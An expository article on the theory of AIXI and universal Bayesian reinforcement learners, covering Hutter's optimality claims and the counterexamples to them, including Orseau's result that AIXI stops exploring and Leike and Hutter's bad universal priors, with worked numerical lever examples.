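# Counterexamples to the optimality of universal and Bayesian reinforcement learners

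## Universal Bayesian agents and the optimality claimed for them

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A universal Bayesian agent is a theoretical learner of this kind that assumes almost nothing about the world. It gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, revises those probabilities as observations arrive, and uses them to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known agent of this type in 2000 under the name AIξ, soon written AIXI. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Researchers use it as a definition of the best behaviour that real systems could approximate.

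To serve as an ideal, AIXI has to be optimal in some sense beyond its own definition. Hutter proposed several such senses between 2000 and 2005. From 2010 onwards, other researchers, and later Hutter himself, constructed environments and priors that undermine most of them. AIXI turned out to lack some of the proposed properties, while others hold for every policy or depend on an arbitrary choice of prior.

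### The interaction loop

At each step, an agent takes an action and an environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is everything exchanged so far. A policy π maps each history to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment ν gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

This setting is far more general than the usual one. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation depends only on the last observation and action. Much of it also assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops both assumptions. Its environments may depend on the whole history, hide most of their state, and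 contain traps, which are regions the agent can never leave.

Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the agent needs a discount function, which gives step k a weight γ(k) such that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γ(t) for the weight that remains from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h, with step t about to begin, is then

V(π, ν, h) = (expected sum of γ(k) · reward(k) over all k ≥ t) / Γ(t).

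Dividing by Γ(t) keeps the value between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where γ(k) is a fixed factor raised to the power k, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps always hold 99% of the remaining weight. Under γ(k) = 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. One of Hutter's main theorems depends on this difference.

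The agent does not know its true environment μ. If it did, it would only have to plan, by finding the policy with the highest value in μ.

### Prediction with a mixture

In papers of 1964 and 1978, Ray Solomonoff had already dealt with the passive half of the problem, in which a predictor sees a sequence of symbols it cannot influence and has to give probabilities for the next one. His prior probability for a string is the chance that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when its program is chosen by coin flips. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so strings with short programs receive most of the weight.

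One can build essentially the same prior as a mixture ξ, a weighted average of all computable probability distributions ν over sequences. Each ν has weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. After data x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), so ν gains weight if it gave x a higher probability than ξ did.

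Suppose the data come from some computable μ. Because μ is one of the terms in the average, ξ gives every string at least w(μ) times its true probability. The predictor's total excess surprise, measured as a logarithm, is therefore at most log(1/w(μ)), which is proportional to K(μ). This leads to Solomonoff's theorem that the expected squared errors of the predictions, summed over all time, stay below a constant multiple of K(μ). Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero. Hutter (2003) concluded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that, leaving aside the computation required, the problem of sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way."

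### From predictor to agent

Hutter's own step was to let the distributions depend on actions. The mixture now ranges over environments, and for percepts e (observations together with rewards) and actions a it reads

ξ(e given a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e given a), summed over all environments ν in the class.

A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy that maximises V(π, ξ, h), the value under its own mixture. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments, with weights 2^(−K(ν)). The class also includes environments that a program can only approximate from below, and these may stop producing percepts. AIXI chooses an action by working through the tree of possible futures, taking the maximum value wherever it acts and the weighted average wherever the environment responds. Each choice of universal Turing machine and discount function gives a different AIXI.

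For example, suppose an agent faces two levers and considers only two environments, A and B. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in both. The agent's prior weights are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and it has two pulls, which count equally.

The left lever gives a reward on the first pull with probability 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.47, slightly below the right lever's 0.5, but its outcome is informative. If it gives a reward, the weight of A rises by Bayes' rule to 0.36 / 0.47, about 0.77, and the chance of a reward on a second pull is 0.66. If it does not, the weight of A drops to about 0.17 and the agent moves to the right lever for an expected 0.5. Starting on the left therefore has an expected total reward of 0.47 + 0.47 × 0.66 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 1.045, against 1.00 for pulling the right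 lever twice, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the left lever first. It needs no exploration bonus, because the plan that includes exploring already has the higher expected reward. With a prior weight of 0.3 on A, starting on the left has an expected total of only 0.91, so the agent pulls the right lever twice.

### The claims

The optimality claims made for AIXI are stronger than the theorems behind them. In the abstract of the founding paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter wrote of "strong arguments" that his model is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The 2003 account includes the numbered claim "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", meaning that no other program can solve or learn significantly faster. The survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still presented AIXI as a mathematical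 "solution" of the AI problem (quotation marks in the original).

Two of these optimality claims appear in Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. Every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal. A policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and every weight is positive. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and strictly better in some environment would therefore have a higher value under the mixture than the Bayes-optimal policy, which by definition has the highest. Hutter called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a very weak one, since every policy satisfies it in the class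 of all computable environments.

Balanced Pareto optimality is a stricter condition. It compares a policy with a rival by subtracting the rival's value from the policy's in each environment, weighting each difference by the prior, and adding up the results. The policy is balanced Pareto optimal if this total is never negative, whoever the rival is. A rival can then gain in some environments only by losing in others, and its weighted losses must be at least as large as its weighted gains. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight, so a rival that gives up 0.0005 of value in the simpler one may gain up to about 0.5 in the more complex one. Since the total equals the policy's value under the mixture minus the rival's, balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to maximising value under the mixture. Leike notes that it is also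 equivalent to having the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter defined in 2007 as a policy's value averaged over all computable environments with universal prior weights. AIXI has the highest score because this measure is based on the objective that AIXI maximises.

### What the agent learns about its own behaviour

Solomonoff's convergence theorem extends to agents. Whatever the agent does, the mixture's predictions of what follows converge to the true probabilities. Hutter remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof. In Leike's version, if the true environment μ is in the class, then for any policy π the difference between V(π, ξ, h) and V(π, μ, h) goes to zero with probability one, along the histories that π produces in μ. The agent's estimate of how much reward its own behaviour will bring therefore converges to the correct value.

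The theorem does not cover actions the agent does not take, a gap Hutter recognized in 2003. For AIXI's choices to converge to the best ones, the mixture's predictions would also have to become accurate for those actions, and he noted that the condition he needed for this fails in some relevant environments.

The levers show how it can fail. Let the agent now live forever under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, and let p be the prior weight of A. Assume, in favour of exploration, that a single pull of the left lever would reveal the true environment. That pull gives 0.3 − 0.6p less expected reward than the right lever, but it raises the expected reward of each later pull by 0.3p. With a factor of 0.9, all later pulls together weigh nine times as much as the present one, so pulling the left lever is worthwhile only if 9 × 0.3p exceeds 0.3 − 0.6p, which means p must be above 1/11.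 Below that, the agent pulls the right lever. Because this lever behaves identically in A and B, the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in, so p stays the same and the agent pulls the right lever forever. If the truth is A, it forgoes 0.3 in expected reward on every pull, even though its predictions about the right lever are exactly correct.

### Changing the universal machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal Turing machine used to measure it, but this does little harm in prediction. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter of some fixed length, say c bits, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most c bits (the invariance theorem). Since the bound on a predictor's total error is proportional to K(μ), the switch adds at most a constant multiple of c to that bound. Leike warns that the added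 constant may be large, and it rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine. But Solomonoff's predictor eventually predicts well even with a terrible machine.

The argument relies on the data being the same whatever the prior. In the lever example, suppose A and B start at even odds. A change in the coding that makes A five bits longer relative to B cuts the odds for A to 1:32. A predictor who watches somebody else pull the left lever can soon recover from this. Each payout multiplies the odds for A by four and each failure divides them by four, so the evidence outweighs the change once payouts exceed failures by three. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would have tried the left lever at even odds. After the change, A has a weight of 1/33, below the threshold of 1/11, so the agent never pulls that lever and never makes the observations that could correct the weight.

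Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only slightly on the choice of universal Turing machine. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### The self-optimizing theorem

The most substantial positive result also comes from the 2002 paper. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward converges to the best achievable. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

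The proof compares shortfalls, meaning the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value in the same environment. Since the Bayes-optimal policy maximises weighted value, its weighted total shortfall is no larger than that of the hypothetical good policy. No shortfall is negative, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by w(μ), is also no larger than the good policy's total. The Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ therefore goes to zero if the good policy's shortfalls go to zero in every environment. The bound on this shortfall includes a factor of 1/w(μ), which is enormous when μ is complex.

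The optimality result then depends on whether the class admits a self-optimizing policy. The class of ergodic Markov decision processes does. In Hutter's sketch, a policy with a lifetime of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimates how the process works, and then exploits the estimate. Its average shortfall shrinks like m^(−1/3). For a single agent that discounts its rewards, the ratio γ(k+1)/γ(k) must also tend to 1, so that the effective horizon grows without limit. The discount 1/k² meets this condition, but geometric discounting does not. The lever problem, an ergodic process with a single state, shows why the condition matters. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting never makes an experiment worth the reward the agent would give up. Under 1/k², the current pull matters less and less relative to future ones, so the agent eventually tries the left lever, however small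 the weight of A.

### Heaven and hell

AIXI's environment class is much larger than the class of ergodic processes and does not meet the theorem's condition. Hutter showed this with two environments. In the first, action 1 at the first step leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and action 0 leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. The second swaps the effects of the two actions. In both environments, the agent's later actions have no effect on its rewards.

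A policy that picks action 1 with probability q has value q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second. The two values sum to 1, so every policy scores one half or less in at least one of them, and a deterministic policy scores 0 in one. An agent that knew its environment would score 1. Better learning does not help, because the agent has no history when it chooses, and by the time it learns which environment it is in, it can no longer use that knowledge. Both environments have very short programs, so AIXI's class contains both. No policy is therefore self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem's condition fails and it does not show that AIXI is self-optimizing there.

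Hutter responded by proposing to compare the agent with an informed one that starts from the same history, so that the wrong first step counts as one mistake and not as a lifetime of lost reward. All actions in hell are equally good, so by this measure the agent behaves optimally from the second step on. He thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. The idea leads to asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to converge to the best value achievable from its current history. Hutter claimed in 2003 that AIXI would achieve this in every problem "of relevance" but left the proof open. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal, but this fails for some universal priors.

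He used a second example to show that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on K(μ) alone. If exactly one of N actions is ever rewarded, any policy may have to try nearly all of them.

The notions of optimality in this literature, several of which Leike lists side by side, are these.

| Notion | What it requires of a policy |
|---|---|
| Bayes optimality | Highest possible value under a given mixture, after every history |
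| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | Against any rival, gains minus losses, weighted by the prior, are never negative |
| Self-optimizing | Average reward converges to the best achievable in every environment of the class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Value converges to the best achievable from the current history |
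| Weak asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from that best value goes to zero on average over time |
| Probably approximately correct | After a step fixed in advance, the shortfall stays below ε with a set high probability |
| Sublinear regret | Total reward lost against the best policy in hindsight grows more slowly than time |

The heaven and hell example rules out the last of these for general environments too, because a policy that takes the wrong first action forever loses one unit of reward at every step.

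### AIXI as a reference point today

Current writing on advanced AI still places AIXI at the top of the scale of intelligence. In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, described a continuum of machine intelligence in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. It runs from human-level systems through superintelligence to "Universal AI", their term for AIXI. They order the continuum by the Legg-Hutter score, which they use informally and do not try to compute. They write that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. This is Bayes optimality, the first row of the table, and AIXI has it by definition.

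Genewein and colleagues also list shortcomings of AIXI, including that it is uncomputable and lies outside the class of environments it can consider. People often treat the choice of universal Turing machine as irrelevant in the limit, because any machine can simulate any other with programs longer by at most a constant. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice. For an agent, it can also matter in the limit. A predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts, but an agent's data depend on its actions, so the constant bound does not protect it in the same way.

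## A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring

The agent with two levers got stuck because of a short horizon and an unfavourable prior. Hutter conjectured in his book on universal AI that AIXI, by contrast, is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. This standard is lenient, because an agent can meet it and still make serious mistakes forever, provided that the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet this standard, and extended the result in 2013.

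### Orseau's theorem

Orseau's main idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter call this "somewhat surprising", because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

Leike states the theorem for any class that contains all computable environments and any prior that gives each of them a positive weight. For every Bayes-optimal policy, the class contains an environment in which, with probability one, from some step t₀ on, the policy's value is exactly 1/2 below the best achievable value. Since the gap is constant from then on, its average over time does not go to zero either, so the policy is neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal.

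The theorem covers every static prior, meaning one that the agent fixes before the first step and afterwards updates only by Bayes' rule. No choice of universal Turing machine avoids the result, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to converge to bad choices of prior. The horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks, must be computable because the environment in the proof uses it. This condition appears in the title of the extended version, Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

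### How the proof works

The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions. Action β gives a reward of 1/2. Action α sends the agent down a corridor where every reward is 0, then back to the starting point. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is just long enough that at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond the exit, so the agent's value on entering is at most 1/t. The best policy in μ is to take β forever, which has a value of 1/2.

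Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its true value at those moments would go to zero, and so would its estimate of that value, because an agent's estimate of its own value converges to the true one. However, μ is deterministic and every observation agrees with it, so the posterior weight of μ never drops below its prior weight w(μ). Taking β forever earns 1/2 in μ, so this plan is always worth at least w(μ) · 1/2 under the mixture. A Bayes-optimal agent never chooses a plan worth less than that, so its estimate cannot go to zero. The agent therefore enters the corridor only finitely often, and there is a step t₀ by which it has left for the last time.

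A second environment ν is identical to μ before t₀. From t₀ on, action α gives reward 1 at every step, while β still gives 1/2. ν is also computable, since a program for it needs only the program for μ and the number t₀. In μ the agent takes only β after t₀. It sees the same history in ν, so it does the same and receives 1/2 forever when it could have received 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

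The corridor makes the counterexample work for far-sighted agents. If an experiment took only one unrewarded step, an agent whose horizon grows with age would lose less and less by experimenting as it aged, and it would keep doing so. The corridor makes each experiment take up nearly the whole effective horizon, so the loss never shrinks. An agent that enters at step 100 spends 44 steps inside with a discount factor of 0.9, and 9,900 steps under the discount 1/(k(k+1)), which gives a growing horizon.

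This also explains why the theorem does not contradict the self-optimizing theorem. Leike calls the latter "a source of great confusion" because Hutter did not make explicit in his book which histories it concerned. It applies to a Bayes-optimal agent only if there are policies that become nearly optimal in every environment of the class, starting from the histories that the agent itself produces. After t₀ the agent's history is the same in μ and ν, but α is nearly worthless in μ and the best action in ν, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. Such policies do exist for finite ergodic Markov decision processes if the horizon grows, so Hutter's positive result still holds for them.

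### An example with numbers

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a case that one can calculate by hand. Action 0 is safe and always pays 1/2. Action 1 is risky: it pays 0 before some unknown start time and 1 from then on. Call the environment with start time i νᵢ, and let ν∞ be the one in which the risky action never pays. The agent's prior weight for ν∞ is 1/2, and its weight for νᵢ is

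w(νᵢ) = 1 / (2(i+1)(i+2)), for i = 0, 1, 2, …

These weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, and they add up to the other half. The discount factor is 0.9, so the present reward carries a tenth of the total weight.

An agent that always plays safe has a value of 0.5. Suppose that it instead tries the risky action once, at step 0, and stays with it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 the environment is ν₀, and the agent earns 1 at every step. With probability 3/4 it earns nothing on the first step and 1/2 on every later one, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Altogether the plan is worth

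0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

So never exploring cannot be optimal. Exploring immediately is not optimal either, because taking two safe actions and then a risky one at step 2 is worth more, about 0.627. By that step, there is a 3/8 probability that the risky action has started to yield reward. Cohen and colleagues do not work out the optimal policy. Showing that the agent has to explore at some point early in its life is enough for their argument.

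Suppose the agent takes the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This eliminates every start time up to 100. The later start times had a combined prior weight of 1/204, against 102/204 for ν∞, so the agent now believes with probability 102/103 that the risky action will never give a reward. Playing safe does not change this belief, because the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every environment.

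Should the agent try again at some later step? Make the most generous assumption, that if the risky action is ever going to pay, then this attempt will earn the maximum value of 1. The attempt is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent plays safe from then on.

A failure well before step 100 can have the same effect. After a failure at step m, the probability that the risky action will ever succeed is 1/(m+3), and the same generous bound rules out another attempt once this probability is below 1/11. Any failure at step 9 or later is therefore the last, so a Bayes-optimal agent in this example makes at most ten failed attempts in an infinite lifetime.

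### Right by its own prior, wrong forever

Suppose that the true environment is ν₂₀₀ and the agent's last attempt failed before step 200. From step 200 on, the risky action would give a reward of 1 every time, but the agent keeps collecting 1/2, which it predicts perfectly. The odds on ν∞ against ν₂₀₀ were 40,602 to 1 before the first step and are the same at step 10,000, because the agent has never taken an action whose outcome differs between the two.

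The agent has made no mistake by its own prior. If environments were drawn at random from that prior, then among agents that had just failed at step 100, on average 102 out of 103 would be right to stop. The remaining one would lose half of its possible reward by stopping, but making all 103 try again would lose more reward than it gained. In the abstract of his 2013 paper, Orseau describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal "in a certain sense" and yet "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues also find it reasonable to stop, given how dangerous exploration can be.

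Genewein and colleagues present the same behaviour as an advantage, writing that AIXI handles the trade-off automatically and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about the environment. The example shows how limited that certainty can be. The failed attempt at step 100 is evidence against early start times but not against later ones, whose low probability comes entirely from the prior. The agent stops exploring without having learned that the risky action is never rewarding, because it expects the loss from further tests to outweigh the gain.

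Someone who accepts the prior has no reason to object to this. But Hutter's conjecture concerned every computable environment, including ones the prior gives very little weight, and in some of those the shortfall is permanent.

### Optimal players of bandit problems

Long before AIXI, economists found optimal decision-makers who never learn the truth. In a two-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between two levers whose chances of paying out are unknown. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a seller who can charge one of a few prices and does not know how demand responds to them. He showed that a seller who experiments optimally is not, in general, certain to eventually find out.

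In the two-lever example from the previous section, suppose that A is true, so the left lever is better, and that the prior odds are even and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts on the left. After one failure, A still has probability 0.2, and the left lever is still worth pulling. Once failures exceed payouts by two, the probability of A is 1/17, below the threshold of 1/11, and the agent abandons the left lever for good. With a true payout rate of 0.8, the chance that failures ever get two ahead is (0.2/0.8)², so the optimal agent has a 1/16 chance of giving up the better lever.

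Later work extended this result beyond a choice between a few prices. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a decision-maker with an infinite, discounted future and fairly general actions. They proved that beliefs converge under general conditions, though not necessarily to the truth, and that whether it is optimal to learn everything depends on the problem. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning in a general class of bandit problems to the discounting of future rewards. In those problems the optimal player uses each lever's own record to compute a score for it, called the Gittins index, and pulls the lever with the highest score. An abandoned lever's score stays the same because its record no longer changes.

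An agent can learn the truth while giving up little expected reward, as measured at the start. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, showed that for any ε > 0, some policy within ε of the optimum learns every parameter that the data can identify. Other policies within the same margin end up with very different beliefs and may never learn the truth. An agent that maximises expected reward exactly cannot choose among these near-optimal policies, so it stops exploring if the optimal policy does.

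Orseau's result goes further than these. AIXI is certain to go wrong in Orseau's environment, whereas a bandit player goes wrong only after an unlucky run of outcomes. A growing horizon also lets a bandit player recover, but it doesn't help AIXI because the corridor keeps lengthening. Both extensions depend on the size of AIXI's environment class. A bandit's levers never change, but the class of all computable environments includes ones that change their behavior after a billion steps.

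### Why passive Bayesian learners fail differently

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a Bayesian who only observes data can also fail to settle on the truth, however much data arrives. This happens in some statistical problems with infinitely many unknowns, even with a reasonable-looking prior. Lattimore and Hutter call Orseau's result "a bit reminiscent" of this but say the details are very different.

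In the Diaconis and Freedman cases, the possibilities form a continuum too large for each to have positive weight. The prior can give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, μ, but none to μ itself. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors contains the factor log(1/w(μ)), which is then infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the errors. But AIXI's environments can be listed one after another, and each has positive weight, including the true one. The bound therefore holds, and the agent's predictions about the results of the actions it actually takes become correct.

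In the passive case, the remedy is a different prior, because more data of the same kind does not help. In the example of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, a single risky action after step 200 would return a reward of 1 and permanently rule out ν∞. Leike notes more generally that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if another policy explores enough for it. Lattimore and Hutter expect that adding a suitable exploration rule would make AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal, at least under geometric discounting. The resulting agent would no longer be Bayes-optimal, since it would sometimes take actions that lose expected reward under its own mixture.

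## Bad universal priors and the criteria they undermine

Orseau showed that for every universal prior, there is an environment in which AIXI stops exploring too soon. Leike and Hutter started instead with any computable policy, however foolish, and showed that some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. An agent with such a prior may never explore.

The constructions work because a universal prior must give every computable environment a positive weight, but the definition does not fix how large each weight is. One can take an ordinary universal mixture ξ, scale all its weights down by the same factor, and give the freed weight to any one environment. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new mixture is also universal.

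This kind of tampering does little harm in prediction. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example in which a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for s, so it assigns s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary computer. This second computer is also universal, but it assigns s a probability of more than one half. A predictor with this prior initially expects s but drops it at the first symbol that does not match, and all its other programs are only one bit longer than before. An agent, however, can keep a bad expectation forever if it never takes the action that would test it.

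### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's first prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that it gives no weight to later rewards. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. On the altered machine, every program begins with a key of m random bits, one for each step. At each step where the bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. It runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would, using the altered actions.

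In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell. If the first bit of the key is 0, the actions work this way, and if it is 1, their effects are swapped. All keys have the same length, so both versions have the same weight, and each action leads to heaven with probability one half. The same happens in every other environment and at every later step. The agent may be able to work out the first bit from its rewards, but this does not help, because the second bit is independent of the first and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Cryptographers hide messages in the same way with a one-time pad.

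The agent's expected reward is therefore the same whatever it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the key shifts them cyclically.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and building it requires knowing the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than the key, the theorem does not hold. They note that prediction has a similar weakness. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K(x) errors on a deterministic sequence x, so if the shortest program for x has more than m bits, the bound allows an error at every one of the first m steps.

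### The dogmatic prior

The second prior needs no finite lifetime. Let π be any computable policy and ξ an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π, producing each observation and reward with the probability that ξ gives it. The first time the agent does something else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it gives 0 at every step after that. Since π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's environment class. The new mixture is

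ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratio matters.

Suppose that the agent has followed π throughout a history h. Up to this point ν has behaved exactly like ξ, so ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

½ · ν(h) / (½ · ν(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1+ε).

The history has cancelled out. However long the agent follows π, and whatever it observes, its belief in ν remains the same.

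If the agent continues to follow π, it expects V(π, ξ, h), because ν and ξ give the same predictions along π. If it deviates, it goes to hell with probability 1/(1+ε) and receives nothing. With the remaining probability, ε/(1+ε), it is in an ordinary environment and can earn at most 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The action π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one as long as the agent expects more than ε from π.

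Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. In his thesis, Leike gave every environment its own hell copy, which extends the theorem to classes that do not contain their own mixture.

### Two levers and a threat

The levers from the earlier examples show how strong the effect is. With equal probability on A and B and a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary agent starts with the left lever, which gives a reward with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The right lever gives a reward with probability 0.5.

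Let π be the policy of always pulling the right lever, and set ε = 0.1. Add two environments, A\* and B\*, which are identical to A and B until the agent pulls the left lever and give a reward of 0 from then on. These hell copies together have a weight of 10/11, and A and B have 1/22 each. Pulling the right lever forever is worth 0.5 in all four environments. Starting on the left is worth nothing in A\* and B\*, at most 0.8 in A and at most 0.5 in B, so altogether it is worth at most

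(0.8 + 0.5)/22 ≈ 0.059.

For ε = 0.1, the general bound ε/(1+ε) is about 0.091. The agent pulls the right lever and learns nothing about hell, because that lever behaves identically in all four environments. After ten thousand pulls, it still assigns probability 10/11 to the hell copies. If the true environment is A, it forgoes 0.3 in expected reward on every pull.

A growing horizon helped the agent in the earlier lever example, but it does not help here. Hell lasts forever, so a far-sighted agent has as much reason to avoid it as a short-sighted one.

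The agent abandons π only if the reward it expects from π becomes very low. To drive it off the right lever, an operator would have to push that lever's expected reward below 0.059, or below 0.001 if ε = 0.001. When the mixture covers all computable environments, the agent's estimate for the right lever also varies with experience, and a long run of failures could push it below ε. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent follows π.

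### Doing worse than chance

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to sequence prediction, the one task in which universal induction has a strong record. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A policy π that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average reward of 1/3. This is well above a threshold of 0.1, so an agent with the dogmatic prior for π keeps following it, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2 on average.

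AIXI keeps guessing wrong even after it can work out the right answer. Its predictions about the consequences of its own actions become accurate, so it eventually foresees that its next guess will earn 0, and since there are only two possible bits, it knows that the other one is right. It doesn't switch because it believes that the right guess will probably send it to hell, while the wrong one preserves the chance of a reward on every third guess.

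In the same way, a dogmatic prior can confine AIXI to any bandit lever, or any loop in a Markov decision process, that has positive expected reward. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy π and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value at the start of its life is within that margin of π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. The proof relies on the effective horizon being finite, so that only finitely many histories fit within it. After each of these histories, π's expected reward under ξ is positive, so one can set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards. AIXI then copies π throughout that horizon. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every deterministic policy has a universal prior under which no other behaviour is optimal.

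### What a bad prior costs in bits

Each of these priors corresponds to a universal Turing machine. The usual measure of how much a bad machine differs from the ordinary one is the length of the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs. Leike lists upper bounds on this length for the two priors above and for a third, the Gödel prior.

The Gödel prior is a bad prior for AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overstate the value they will achieve. It then follows the verified program that claims the highest value. Leike's machine runs every program as the ordinary machine does, but it also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a claimed value of 2, although values never exceed 1. This never happens if arithmetic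 is consistent. But to verify any program, AIXItl would have to prove that it never happens, and Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore verifies no programs and has none to follow.

| Prior | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine's programs on the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m, the agent's lifetime | enough to describe m, plus a constant |
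| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | enough to describe π and ε, plus a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | enough to describe the axioms of arithmetic, plus a constant |

An indifference prior for a lifetime of a thousand steps requires a thousand bits. A dogmatic prior requires far fewer, only 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 20 bits for ε = 10⁻⁶. By the invariance theorem, 4 bits make almost no difference to a predictor, but they can determine every action an agent takes.

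### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter based their measure on an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is its value at the start, before any history. The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class includes environments that always give a reward of 1 and others that always give 0. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". Scoring so low is as hard as scoring high, since inverting the rewards turns one task into the other. No computable policy attains either extreme, but computable policies come as close as one likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an enormous lookup table of AIXI's actions in its first 459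 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI itself.

AIXI gets the highest score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure if both use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that if the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. They take a computable policy with a score close to the minimum and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy. The resulting agent is still AIXI by definition, because it acts Bayes-optimally under a universal prior.

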